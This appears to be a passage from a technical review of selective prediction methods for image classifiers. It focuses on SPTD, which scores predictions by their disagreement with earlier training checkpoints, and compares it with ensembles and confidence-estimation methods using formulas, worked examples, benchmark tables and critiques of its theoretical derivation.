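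When Agarwal and colleagues used only the first three epochs of training, the relation reversed, and images with high scores had fewer errors than average. Their explanation is that easy examples drive most of the early changes to the network and hard ones drive the late changes. This is a good reason to treat early and late instability differently, as SPTD does with its weights, although SPTD doesn't reverse the sign. The reversal may not apply to label changes, since gradients and labels can behave differently.

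Rabanser and colleagues call this the work closest to their own, and give two reasons to prefer SPTD. Calculating the gradients takes more computation, because each checkpoint's output has to be traced back to the pixels after the prediction, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't study the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. They did find that the images with the lowest scores had a lower error rate than the whole test set, an effect that selective prediction relies on.

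### Averaging checkpoints for accuracy

Checkpoints from a single training run can also form an ensemble. *Checkpoint Ensembles* (2017) averages the predictions of the best checkpoints from one run. On text, images and health records, this beat both the single checkpoint with the best validation result and two methods that average the parameters instead of the predictions. It achieved part of the improvement that an ensemble of separately trained networks provides.

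The trouble is that accurate checkpoints tend to resemble one another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, addressed this by changing the learning rate. Normally it falls during training, so that the network settles into one good set of parameters. They divided the T training steps into M cycles instead and raised the rate abruptly at the start of each one:

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\left(\frac{\pi \,\text{mod}(t-1, \lceil T/M \rceil)}{\lceil T/M \rceil}\right) + 1\right)$$

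With 300 epochs, six cycles and a starting learning rate of 0.2, the rate falls to 0.1 after 25 epochs and almost to 0 after 50, then jumps back to 0.2. The low rate lets the network settle, and the jump pushes it toward a different solution. Huang and colleagues saved a snapshot of the network just before each jump and averaged the softmax outputs of the last few snapshots.

In their comparison with an ordinary schedule, averaging snapshots lowered the error rate only when the schedule included the jumps. On CIFAR-100, a single large network had an error rate of 19.25%, an average of equally spaced snapshots from a normal training run had 19.30%, and an average of snapshots from the cyclic run had 17.41%. On CIFAR-10, the three error rates were 3.74%, 3.80% and 3.44%. In a test with a smaller network, the snapshots did about as well as two independently trained networks but took only as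 much training as one.

The saving applies only to training. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out that the memory and computing needed for a prediction still grow in proportion to the number of snapshots. SPTD also needs this memory and computing for each checkpoint it uses, but it doesn't require a special learning rate and never replaces the final model's answer.

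### Confidence from earlier snapshots

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) also keeps the final model's answer and uses earlier snapshots only to estimate confidence in it. The reason is a flaw in the softmax response. Geifman and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 for 250 epochs and tracked the 1% of images on which it ended up most confident. The network classified these images correctly by about epoch 25, and its confidence in them levelled off around epoch 80.

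Geifman and colleagues then checked how well each snapshot's confidence ranked errors within the more confident half of 10,000 images. The ranking improved until about epoch 130 and then got worse, and the final model's ranking was among the worst. For the less confident half, the ranking improved throughout training, and the final model's was the best. They suggest that late training concentrates on the hard examples, whose loss is still high, and disturbs the confidence in the easy ones as a side effect.

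They measured this with the excess area, which is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking. In the earlier example of ten predictions, the excess area would be 0.22 − 0.11 = 0.11. This subtraction removes much of the advantage a more accurate classifier would otherwise have.

Their more elaborate remedy divides inputs into groups by confidence and finds the best snapshot for each group. It needs additional labelled data and a great deal of computing. The simpler one takes k evenly spaced snapshots, from 40% of the way through training to the end, and averages the probability that they give to the final model's label:

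$$\kappa(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\big(f_T(x) \mid x\big)$$

This method works on new inputs without their labels and requires one training run. Among earlier methods, it is the most similar to SPTD. Both take the final label and measure how well earlier versions of the network supported it.

SPTD and the average probability of the final label can still rank inputs differently. Suppose there are two classes and four snapshots, and the final label's probability was 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95 for one photograph and 0.45, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 for another. The averages are 0.65 and 0.86, so the first photograph looks more suspect. SPTD gives the first a score of 0, because the final label was the more probable class in every snapshot, and gives the second a positive score, because the final label was the less probable class in one snapshot. SPTD doesn't measure how much more probable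 the final label was, and the average gives equal weight to every snapshot from the last 60% of training.

Geifman and colleagues applied the average to four confidence scores, including the softmax response, on up to four image collections and with three choices of k. The average reduced the excess area in 39 of the 42 comparisons, and the three failures all came with only ten snapshots. For the softmax response with 30 snapshots, the reduction was 22% on CIFAR-100, 6% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet.

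SPTD's heavy weights on late checkpoints may be compatible with the finding that late training makes confidence estimates less reliable, because that damage occurs among easy inputs. Labels that still change near the end of training usually belong to hard inputs, so late checkpoints will mostly agree with the final model on easy ones. Differences between the easy inputs' SPTD scores should therefore come mainly from earlier disagreements, and both methods would rely on the earlier part of training for these inputs. Neither paper tested this explanation.

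### Training on the history

Training can also use the record of right and wrong predictions. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adds a correctness ranking loss to the usual loss. For each training example, it uses c, the share of times so far that the network classified the example correctly. When two examples have different values of c, the network's confidence should be higher on the one with the higher c, by at least the difference in c. If the values of c are 0.9 and 0.6, confidences of 0.95 and 0.60 cause no extra loss, but confidences of 0.95 and 0.80 do, because they are only 0.15 apart and the required gap is 0.3.

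The confidence can be the softmax response, the margin between the top two classes, or a rescaled entropy. The network learns nothing from many pairs because an accurate network gets most training examples right nearly every time, so their shares are almost equal.

This method needs correct labels only for the training examples. After training, the network's ordinary confidence already reflects its training history, so evaluating a new input takes one pass through one network and no saved checkpoints. But someone has to choose the method before training, whereas SPTD can still help with a network that has already been trained, provided its checkpoints are still available.

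### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, each trained to the end from its own random start. It predicts the class with the highest average softmax output, and that average is its confidence. Geifman and colleagues, who credit this use of ensembles to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, found it the best of the four existing scores on every dataset they tried.

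Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0.90 to the class "dog" for the same photograph. Each network has at least 90% confidence in its own answer, but the average probability for dog is 0.63. The ensemble still answers dog, with lower confidence because the networks disagree. If all three had made the same confident mistake, averaging would not have lowered the confidence, so an ensemble depends on its members making different mistakes.

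Networks trained from different random starts seem to learn different functions, and *Deep Ensembles* (2019) attributes the success of ensembles to this. Methods that vary the parameters around a single solution can move far from it and still produce nearly the same predictions.

Geifman and colleagues' experiments allow a comparison between a history and an ensemble. The table gives the excess area multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better. "With history" means the average over 30 snapshots of each network.

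| Dataset | Softmax response | Softmax response with history | Ensemble | Ensemble with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.78 | 4.49 | 3.74 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.97 | 39.90 | 34.73 | 30.72 |
| House numbers | 4.24 | 3.77 | 3.69 | 3.55 |
| ImageNet | 99.68 | 96.09 | 90.95 | 88.84 |

The history of one network gave between about 30% and 85% of the ensemble's improvement over the plain softmax response. Adding the history to the ensemble improved it further, so the snapshots contain some information that separate networks do not. SPTD came closer, matching a deep ensemble in most of Rabanser and colleagues' comparisons. The ensemble's main drawback is that ten members require ten full training runs.

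### Two runs and the test error

Disagreement between separate runs can also be used to estimate a network's overall accuracy. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network twice on the same training set and counted how often the two gave different labels to new inputs. The share of inputs on which they disagreed was close to the test error, and measuring it requires no correct labels. Earlier work had found a similar match for networks trained on separate training sets.

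There is no obvious reason why the two numbers should match. Jiang and colleagues derive the match from a condition called class-aggregated calibration. Imagine training the network a great many times, and let h with the subscript k be the share of these runs that give input x the label k. The condition is that, for every value q,

$$\frac{\sum_k P\big(Y = k,\; h_k(X) = q\big)}{\sum_k P\big(h_k(X) = q\big)} = q$$

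Among all cases in which a share q of the runs votes for some class, whichever class it is, that class should be correct in a share q of them.

The match follows from two short formulas. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on an input with probability

$$\sum_k h_k(x)\,\big(1 - h_k(x)\big)$$

A randomly chosen run is wrong with probability

$$\sum_k P(Y = k \mid x)\,\big(1 - h_k(x)\big)$$

The formulas differ only in their first factor, which is the share of votes for a class in one and the probability that the class is correct in the other. The condition makes these factors equal on average wherever the share of votes is the same, so the formulas have the same average over all inputs.

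For instance, suppose that for every photograph in a group, 80% of the runs predict "dog" and 20% predict "cat". Two random runs disagree on a photograph with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, whatever it shows. If 80% of the photographs show dogs and the rest show cats, a random run's expected error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. But the expected error rate is 0.20 if they all show dogs and 0.80 if they all show cats.

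Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, accept the mathematics but doubt its practical value. They found that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, so the estimate of the error rate is least reliable when a user would most want a warning. Checking the calibration on a new dataset requires correct labels, and with those one could count the errors directly. The disagreement rate is still an easy first indication of the error rate on data that resemble the training set, but a low value on unfamiliar data is weak evidence that the network is doing well.

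Even if the disagreement rate exactly matched the error rate, the disagreements would not identify the errors. Suppose two networks each classify 100 photographs as cat or dog, each gets 10 wrong, and they disagree on exactly 10. With only two classes, one network is wrong in every disagreement, so the disagreements account for 10 of the 20 errors. The other 10 must come from 5 photographs that both networks get wrong. Half of each network's errors are therefore among the 90 photographs on which the two agree.

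Rejecting the first network's predictions wherever the two networks disagree would catch 5 errors and discard 5 correct answers. The error rate on the remaining photographs would be 5 in 90, or 5.6%. That is a useful drop from 10%, but much smaller than one might expect from the two rates being equal. With more classes the split can be different, because two networks can disagree and both be wrong.

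### Checkpoints from one run share mistakes

Checkpoints from one run share the same random initialization and the same training path up to the point where the earlier one was saved. Rabanser and colleagues also halved the learning rate every 25 epochs, so in the last 25 of 200 epochs it was only 1/128 of its original value, and neighbouring checkpoints had little opportunity to diverge. Such checkpoints can disagree on almost no inputs even when the network makes many errors, so their disagreement rate, unlike that between separate runs, cannot be used as an estimate of the test error.

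Huang and colleagues found that, in a run with an ordinary learning-rate schedule, the softmax outputs of the last three of six snapshots were highly correlated. When they gradually blended the parameters of each of the two preceding snapshots into those of the final model, they saw no sign of a barrier in test error, which suggests that all three had settled into the same solution. The early snapshots differed more, but they also made many more errors. Separate runs avoid this trade-off because each network can be accurate and still reach a different solution.

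If a mistake arises early and every later checkpoint repeats it, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of separately trained networks, because the checkpoints are not independent. Separately trained networks can also share a mistake, such as classifying birds that look like airplanes as airplanes.

Still, checkpoints that barely improve accuracy when combined can be useful for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. Averaging snapshots from an ordinary run barely improved accuracy in Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, while Geifman and colleagues reduced the excess area by a fifth on the same dataset, also with a learning rate that only fell. The comparison is rough because the networks were different. Combining checkpoints improves accuracy only if they can outvote the final model when it is wrong, but for ranking they only need to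 assign slightly less confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

In the following table, the column on correct labels refers to the input that the method scores. Every method uses a labelled training set.

| Method | What it records | Correct label needed | Works on new inputs | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | Changes from right to wrong | Yes | No | 1 |
| Dataset cartography | Mean and spread of the correct label's probability | Yes | No | 1 |
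| Prediction depth | Layer from which all votes match the final label | No | Yes | 1 |
| Variance of gradients | Changes in each pixel's influence between checkpoints | No | Yes | 1 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | Average prediction of the best checkpoints | No | Yes | 1 |
| Snapshot ensemble | Average prediction at the ends of learning-rate cycles | No | Yes | 1, with a special schedule |
| Average over earlier snapshots | Mean probability of the final label | No | Yes | 1 |
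| Correctness ranking loss | Share of correct predictions during training | Only for training examples | Yes, through the network's confidence | 1, with an added loss |
| Deep ensemble | Average prediction of separate networks | No | Yes | 1 per member |
| Disagreement of two runs | Share of inputs with different labels | No | Yes, as one number for the whole set | 2 |
| SPTD | Weighted disagreements with the final label | No | Yes | 1 |

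## Why late disagreement should indicate an error

SPTD's formula does not explain why a prediction that changed late in training should be wrong more often than one that settled early. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Training examples that fit the pattern the network is learning settle on their final label early.
2. New inputs behave like training examples of the same kind.
3. The network is mostly right about inputs whose label settled early.
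4. The network is wrong more often about inputs whose label kept changing.

Studies of forgetting and learning speed support the claim that predictions for typical training examples settle early. This happens because typical examples resemble many others. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images of dogs, an SGD step that improves the prediction for one ordinary dog usually improves it for many others. Steps that improve predictions for other images do little for an unusual one, and can undo what the network had learned about it.

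Rabanser and colleagues assume that predictions for new inputs change during training in the same way as predictions for training examples. This is plausible for ordinary inputs, because a network has no separate procedure for images it trained on. A new photograph that closely resembles many training images should get predictions similar to theirs at every checkpoint. The assumption is weaker for unusual inputs. SGD keeps pushing the prediction for an unusual training image toward its label, and the network usually learns it in the end. SGD doesn't do this for a new image, so the prediction for an unusual one may never settle, or may settle on the class of whatever the image resembles.

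The argument also assumes that the data stay the same throughout training. Rabanser warns in his thesis that if the data change, for instance from easy examples to hard ones, the early checkpoints will have learned a different task. A disagreement may then reflect the change in data rather than uncertainty about the input.

Premises 3 and 4 are closely connected because the network has one overall error rate. If it is wrong more often than average about inputs whose label kept changing, it must be wrong less often than average about the others. This argument makes no assumption about how networks learn.

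### What one disagreement implies

Suppose there are two classes, and compare one checkpoint with the final model. Let A with the subscript t be the checkpoint's accuracy, A with the subscript T the final model's accuracy, and d the share of inputs on which they disagree. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let u be the share of inputs on which only the checkpoint is right and s the share on which only the final model is right. Then

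$$u + s = d, \qquad u - s = A_t - A_T$$

The second equation holds because the inputs that both get right add equally to both accuracies. Adding the equations gives 2u, and dividing by 2d gives the chance that the final model is wrong when the two disagree:

$$P(\text{final wrong} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_t - A_T}{2d}$$

The following table applies this to 10,000 inputs, with invented figures for a late and an early checkpoint.

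| | Late checkpoint | Early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint's accuracy | 92% | 60% |
| Final model's accuracy | 93% | 93% |
| Disagreements | 600 | 3,900 |
| Disagreements in which the final model is wrong | 250 | 300 |
| Final model's error rate where they disagree | 42% | 8% |
| Final model's error rate where they agree | 4.8% | 6.6% |

The final model's overall error rate is 7%. The rate is 42% when the model disagrees with the late checkpoint, but only 8% when it disagrees with the early one. Most early disagreements only show that the network has improved since then. If abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error, Chow's rule would reject the predictions with a 42% risk and keep those with an 8% risk. This difference is a reason to give late disagreements more weight.

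However, the formula depends on the accuracy gap relative to the number of disagreements. If the late checkpoint disagreed with the final model on only 1% of inputs, and the final model were one percentage point more accurate, every change would be a correction. Late changes suggest errors only when labels change in both directions, from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If the two accuracies are equal, the final model is wrong in exactly half of the disagreements, however few there are.

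With two classes, if the checkpoint is less accurate than the final model, the final model is wrong in fewer than half of the cases where they disagree. After a single disagreement, the final model's label is therefore still the better guess on average. Abstaining can be sensible, but switching to the checkpoint's label would lower accuracy.

With more than two classes, the checkpoint and the final model can disagree and both be wrong. If this happens on a share w of all inputs, the formula gains a term:

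$$P(\text{final wrong} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_t - A_T}{2d} + \frac{w}{2d}$$

If both are wrong in a fifth of the late checkpoint's 600 disagreements, w is 0.012 and the chance of an error rises from 42% to 52%. A disagreement is therefore stronger evidence of an error when the network often switches between two wrong classes.

### The disagreement curves

Rabanser and colleagues looked for this pattern in real networks. In each of four image datasets, they split the training images and the test images by whether the final model classified them correctly. For every checkpoint, they plotted the share of each group that the checkpoint labeled differently from the final model.

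Among correctly classified images, this share fell quickly toward zero, though more slowly on the harder collections. The curves for correctly classified training and test images overlapped. Among misclassified images, the share was much larger and stayed high for long stretches of training. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 with a different type of network. The share for training images and correctly classified test images dropped suddenly from nearly 1 to 0 on the easier collections, and more gradually on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

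The overlap supports the assumption that new inputs behave like training examples, at least for the inputs that the network gets right. But part of the pattern would appear in any network that improves with training. When the final model is right about an image, any checkpoint that disagrees with it is wrong. The curve for correct images is therefore the checkpoint's error rate on those images, and it falls as the checkpoints become more accurate. All the curves must also end at zero, because the last point compares the final model with itself. The evidence that late disagreement indicates an error is therefore the gap between correct and misclassified images shortly before the end.

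The paper also plots the variance of the disagreements in each group, but this adds no evidence beyond their average. Each disagreement is either 0 or 1, so if the average is e, the variance is e(1 − e). With ten classes, an untrained network disagrees with the final model on about 90% of images, so the variance starts at about 0.09. It rises to 0.25 as the disagreement falls to 50%, then decreases. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues describe the variance as decreasing after an initial phase.

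The curves show how often errors come with a disagreement, but a user who sees a disagreement wants to know how likely it is to indicate an error. In the invented example, the late checkpoint disagrees on 250 of the final model's 700 errors (36%) and on 350 of its 9,300 correct predictions (4%). The curves are far apart, but most of the disagreements (350 of 600) are still on correct predictions, because the final model makes many more correct predictions than errors.

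The curves are also averages. A late disagreement rate of 36% among errors could mean that each error disagrees at about a third of the late checkpoints, in which case a good score could catch nearly all of them. It could also mean that 36% of the errors disagree at every late checkpoint and the other 64% disagree at none. SPTD would score those stable errors as safe.

Such curves could supply the weights directly. Let q be the share of a group that disagrees at checkpoint t, with one value for the final model's errors and another for its correct predictions. If the disagreements at different checkpoints were independent within each group, the best ranking would come from adding up this weight for every disagreement:

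$$\lambda_t = \log \frac{q_t^{\text{wrong}}\,(1 - q_t^{\text{right}})}{q_t^{\text{right}}\,(1 - q_t^{\text{wrong}})}$$

The late checkpoint in the example has a weight of 2.65. The early checkpoint disagrees on 43% of the errors and 39% of the correct predictions, so its weight is only 0.17. This supports adding up disagreements and giving later ones more weight. It doesn't lead to the formula (t/T)^k, though, and the independence assumption is unrealistic because neighbouring checkpoints mostly assign the same labels.

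### Two overlapping clouds of points

Rabanser and colleagues illustrate their argument with an artificial problem simple enough to check by calculation. They drew 1,000 points for each of two classes from bell-shaped distributions in a plane, centred at (a, 0) and (−a, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classes overlap less as a increases. For a = 0, 0.5, 1 and 5, they used SGD to train a logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line, for 1,000 epochs. They then compared the softmax response with the SPTD score across the plane.

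The true probability that a point belongs to the right-hand cloud depends only on its horizontal coordinate:

$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2 a x_1}}$$

The best border is the vertical line halfway between the centres, and its accuracy follows from the bell curve.

| a | Distance between centres | Best possible accuracy | True probability at x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
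| 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | 84% | 88% |
| 5 | 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At a = 5, the classifier found the best border, its confidence was appropriate, and SPTD gave low scores everywhere. As the clouds moved together, the classifier became overconfident. It was nearly certain about all but a small region of the plane, even though the border jumped between SGD steps. SPTD gave high scores to a much larger region. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that SPTD finds ambiguity that the softmax response misses, and that the two agree when the problem is easy.

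However, logistic regression should do well here, because the true probability is itself a logistic regression with a horizontal weight of 2a. At a = 0, the best weights are zero and the confidence should be 50% everywhere. Chance variation in 2,000 points would typically move each weight by about 0.05, which raises the confidence to only about 53% at a distance of three units. High confidence therefore suggests that SGD had not settled near the best solution, probably because its steps were too large. Large steps would also make the border jump around, so a single cause may make the softmax response look bad and SPTD look good in this experiment.

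In an extended version, Rabanser and colleagues added a deep ensemble and self-adaptive training, which teaches a network to abstain by using its earlier predictions during training. Both did better than the softmax response but were more confident far from the data. The paper treats this as a limitation and prefers SPTD's more even uncertainty. That preference makes sense at a = 0, where every point is equally ambiguous, but not at a = 1, where a point three units to the right of the border has a 99.8% probability of belonging to the right-hand cloud. Marking that point as uncertain would mean rejecting a prediction that is nearly always correct.

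### The effect of the learning rate

A more general objection is that the border's jumping depends on the learning rate. At a constant rate, the random mini-batches keep the parameters moving. If the rate falls to zero slowly enough, the parameters of a logistic regression settle and the labels stop changing, even though the clouds overlap as much as before.

A simplified version of the case a = 0.5 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the border is fixed at the halfway line, so that only the horizontal weight can change, and its sign determines which side gets which label. The best weight is 1. If SGD scatters the weight around 1 in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the weight is negative at 16% of the checkpoints, and every label in the plane is reversed at each of those. If a lower learning rate reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, the weight is negative at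 only about 3 checkpoints in 100,000. SPTD then finds almost no disagreement, but the classifier still mislabels about 31% of the points.

The learning rate also affects disagreement in real networks. In their 2022 experiments, Rabanser and colleagues halved the rate after 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and after 50, 100 and 150 epochs on CIFAR-100, and they note that these changes are visible in the disagreement curves. Rabanser acknowledges that an aggressive learning-rate schedule or an extremely large network can make the late solutions almost identical, which weakens the signal. He suggests keeping more checkpoints, training again with the data in a different order, or adding a small ensemble.

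The objection limits SPTD but doesn't invalidate it. SPTD can rank inputs as long as their scores differ, even if overall disagreement is low. As the parameters settle, predictions for inputs close to the border should keep changing longest, so even a few late changes can be informative, and the record still contains the earlier changes. SPTD also worked on the image collections, although the learning rate had become very small by the end of training. But two networks trained with different learning rate schedules can have very different scores for equally risky predictions. A long final phase at a tiny learning rate would also fill the most heavily weighted part of the record with near copies of the final model.

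Rabanser gives a more theoretical reason to expect a signal. Some researchers treat the parameters that SGD visits as samples from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution that gives more weight to parameters that explain the training data well. On this view, disagreement among late checkpoints means that several plausible models give different answers. Rabanser argues that this disagreement reflects both a lack of data and overlap between classes.

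The overlap between the two clouds is a problem for this argument. With more data, the posterior narrows around the best border, so plausible models agree about every point except those very close to it. At a = 0.5, a point one unit to the right of the border has a 27% chance of belonging to the left-hand cloud, yet almost every plausible model would give it the same label. SPTD would detect this ambiguity only if SGD's noise were large enough to move the border past the point.

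### Which data could have produced this training run?

Rabanser and colleagues offer another argument for their score, based on an idea called forging from research on machine unlearning. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example after a person asks a company to delete their records. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) explains that training again without the deleted data is the rigorous solution but is often too expensive, so a company may be tempted to forge a training record that leaves out the data and still leads to nearly the same model.

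This is possible because an SGD step depends on its mini-batch only through the gradient, so a different mini-batch with nearly the same gradient produces nearly the same step. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls two datasets forgeable for a given model if either could feasibly have produced its parameters, apart from a small error at each step. The idea comes from Thudi and colleagues, who proved in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that such datasets exist for mini-batch SGD. Thudi later helped develop SPTD.

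If a new input could have been in the training set without changing the trained network, the network has in effect trained on it and will probably classify it correctly. In 2022 Rabanser and colleagues summarized this basis for detecting errors as "optimized = correct (often)". Searching through mini-batches can show that an input could have been part of the training data, but a failed search doesn't show that it couldn't have been. The researchers therefore looked for behaviour that most training examples share, and proposed rejecting inputs that lack it.

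The claim that different data can produce the same model is only roughly true. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) tested existing forging methods. Replacing a whole mini-batch produced an error several orders of magnitude larger than the small differences that arise from repeating the same calculation. Replacing a single example produced an error that was sometimes close to those differences and sometimes far larger. *The Measure of Deception* adds that even minor changes to the data can lead to qualitatively different models. These findings weaken SPTD's connection to forging more than they weaken the method itself, because SPTD would need only similar predictions, not identical parameters.

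To describe the behaviour of training examples, Rabanser and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average. Pick a training example at random, and let p be 1 if checkpoint t disagrees with the final model about it and 0 otherwise. Call the average of p over the training set e and its variance v. For a new input with disagreement a at that checkpoint,

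$$P\big(|p_t - e_t| \ge |a_t - e_t|\big) \le \frac{v_t}{(a_t - e_t)^2}$$

A training example has the same record as the new input only if it matches at every checkpoint. The share of training examples with that record can therefore be no larger than the smallest of these limits:

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_T \mid \text{training example}) \le \min_{t:\, a_t \ne e_t} \frac{v_t}{(a_t - e_t)^2}$$

Suppose 2% of training examples disagree at some late checkpoint, so e is 0.02 and v is 0.0196. If the new input also disagrees there, the limit is 0.0196/0.98², or 2.04%. For any disagreement, Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit of e/(1 − e), which is slightly higher than e, the exact share of training examples that disagree. The inequality isn't really needed here, because that share is already known.

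More seriously, the proof limits how often training points have such a record, but the paper presents the bound as a limit on the probability that an input with that record is a training point. These two probabilities can be very different. Suppose there are 50,000 training images and 10,000 others, and 1% of the training images but only 0.1% of the others have a certain record. Then 500 training images and 10 others have it, so an image with this record has a 98% probability of being a training image, although only 1% of training images have the record. Getting from one probability to the other requires knowing how common the record is among other inputs. Rabanser and colleagues mention in a footnote that such information might refine the bound, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

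An input could have belonged to some training set and still have the wrong label, so even a correct estimate of this probability wouldn't establish whether the label is correct. A network can train successfully on wrong labels, as one did when Baldock and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Because SPTD follows only the final model's label, an image of a bird that looks like an airplane can also have the same record as a typical training image labeled "airplane".

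### From the bound to the score

To turn the bound into a score, Rabanser and colleagues set e to 0 at every checkpoint, because disagreements soon become rare among training examples. The limit for a disagreement is then v. Strictly, v would also have to be 0, since a quantity that is only ever 0 or 1 and averages 0 has no variance. But the approximation does little harm, because e and v are almost equal when e is small. Rabanser and colleagues report similar results without it.

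If the variance falls steadily, it is smallest at the last of an input's disagreements, so the bound leads to the last-disagreement score. SPTD uses the weighted sum, which has less theoretical support because Rabanser and colleagues did not derive it from the bound.

The formulas that connect the bound to the sum contain two further problems, both visible in the version in Rabanser's thesis. The first concerns the shape of the variance curve. According to the text, the variance falls convexly, which means quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The thesis approximates it by

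$$v_t = 1 - t^k, \qquad k \ge 1$$

where t has to run from 0 to 1 for the formula to make sense. With k = 1, this is a straight line. With k = 2, the value is 0.94 after a quarter of training, 0.75 after half and 0.44 after three quarters, so it falls slowly at first and then faster, the opposite of the description. In 2022, Rabanser and colleagues used values of k between 0 and 1, which do give a convex curve when k is below 1. The later version changed the range but kept the description.

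The other problem is in the weights. Dividing each disagreement by its variance gives it a weight of 1/(1 − t^k), but SPTD's weight is (t/T)^k. The thesis and the 2025 paper both state that the two sums correspond exactly. For k = 2, the weights are clearly different:

| Share of training completed | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 − t²) | 1.01 | 1.33 | 5.26 | 50.3 |
| t² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

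The bound's weights, in the upper row, grow without limit toward the end of training and never fall below 1, so early disagreements always count. SPTD's weights start near 0 and stop at 1. The two sets of weights can therefore rank inputs in opposite orders. In the earlier example with ten checkpoints, input A disagreed at checkpoints 1, 2 and 3. SPTD gives A a score of 0.14 and gives an input that disagreed only at checkpoint 6 a score of 0.36, so A looks safer. With the bound's weights, A scores 3.15 and the other input 1.56, so A looks more suspect. The last-disagreement score avoids this problem because it ranks inputs the same way under any weights that rise during training.

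In 2022 Rabanser and colleagues said that they offer no formal guarantee of correctness and that the bound and the measured curves only informed the design. They also named two kinds of exception. A network can be right about an input whose label never settled, in which case SPTD would discard a correct answer. A label can also settle on the wrong class, as in a stable error.

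## How well the score separates right from wrong predictions in tests

Checkpoints can disagree on a right prediction or agree on a wrong one, so the value of SPTD depends on how often this happens in real networks. Rabanser and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 and Stanford Cars. On each dataset they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, for 200 epochs (400 for Stanford Cars). They averaged the results over five random runs.

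The tests compared SPTD with softmax response, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and self-adaptive training. Earlier studies had found self-adaptive training better than several other methods that train a network to abstain.

After an initial phase of ordinary training, self-adaptive training replaces each example's label with a target, a running average of the original label and the network's own predictions. With a momentum of 0.9, each update keeps 90% of the old target and takes 10% from the current prediction. If a photograph labelled "dog" gets a dog probability of 0.2 every time, its target for dog falls from 1 to 0.92, then 0.85, and reaches about 0.3 after 20 updates. An extra class for abstaining receives the weight that the label loses, so the network learns to abstain on examples whose labels it keeps failing to reproduce. Rabanser and colleagues trained networks this way but ranked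 the predictions by softmax response, because Feng and colleagues had found in 2023 that this works better than the extra class. They also added a term to the loss that encourages confident predictions.

The table gives the selective accuracy in percent at three coverage levels. The last column uses the average of ten SPTD scores, one calculated from the checkpoints of each ensemble member.

| Dataset | Coverage | Softmax response | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble | SPTD | Ensemble with SPTD |
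|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 96.4 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 78.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 92.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| Food101 | 90% | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
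| Food101 | 70% | 92.1 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 94.6 |
| Food101 | 50% | 97.3 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 90% | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 70% | 90.8 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 50% | 95.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

Even a difference of two percentage points can mean a much better choice of which images to reject. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, every method in the comparison started from an accuracy of 75.1%, or 2,490 errors. At 90% coverage, each method rejects 1,000 images.

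| Score | Accuracy on the 9,000 accepted images | Errors among the 1,000 rejected images |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 75.1% | 249 |
| Softmax response | 78.2% | 528 |
| Self-adaptive training | 78.9% | 591 |
| Ensemble | 80.2% | 708 |
| SPTD | 80.4% | 726 |
| Ensemble with SPTD | 81.1% | 789 |
| Perfect order | 83.4% | 1,000 |

Almost half of the predictions that softmax response rejects are correct, compared with about a quarter for SPTD. In practice, no score can rank every correct prediction above every wrong one, partly because some images are ambiguous and it is impossible to tell from the image which label they were given.

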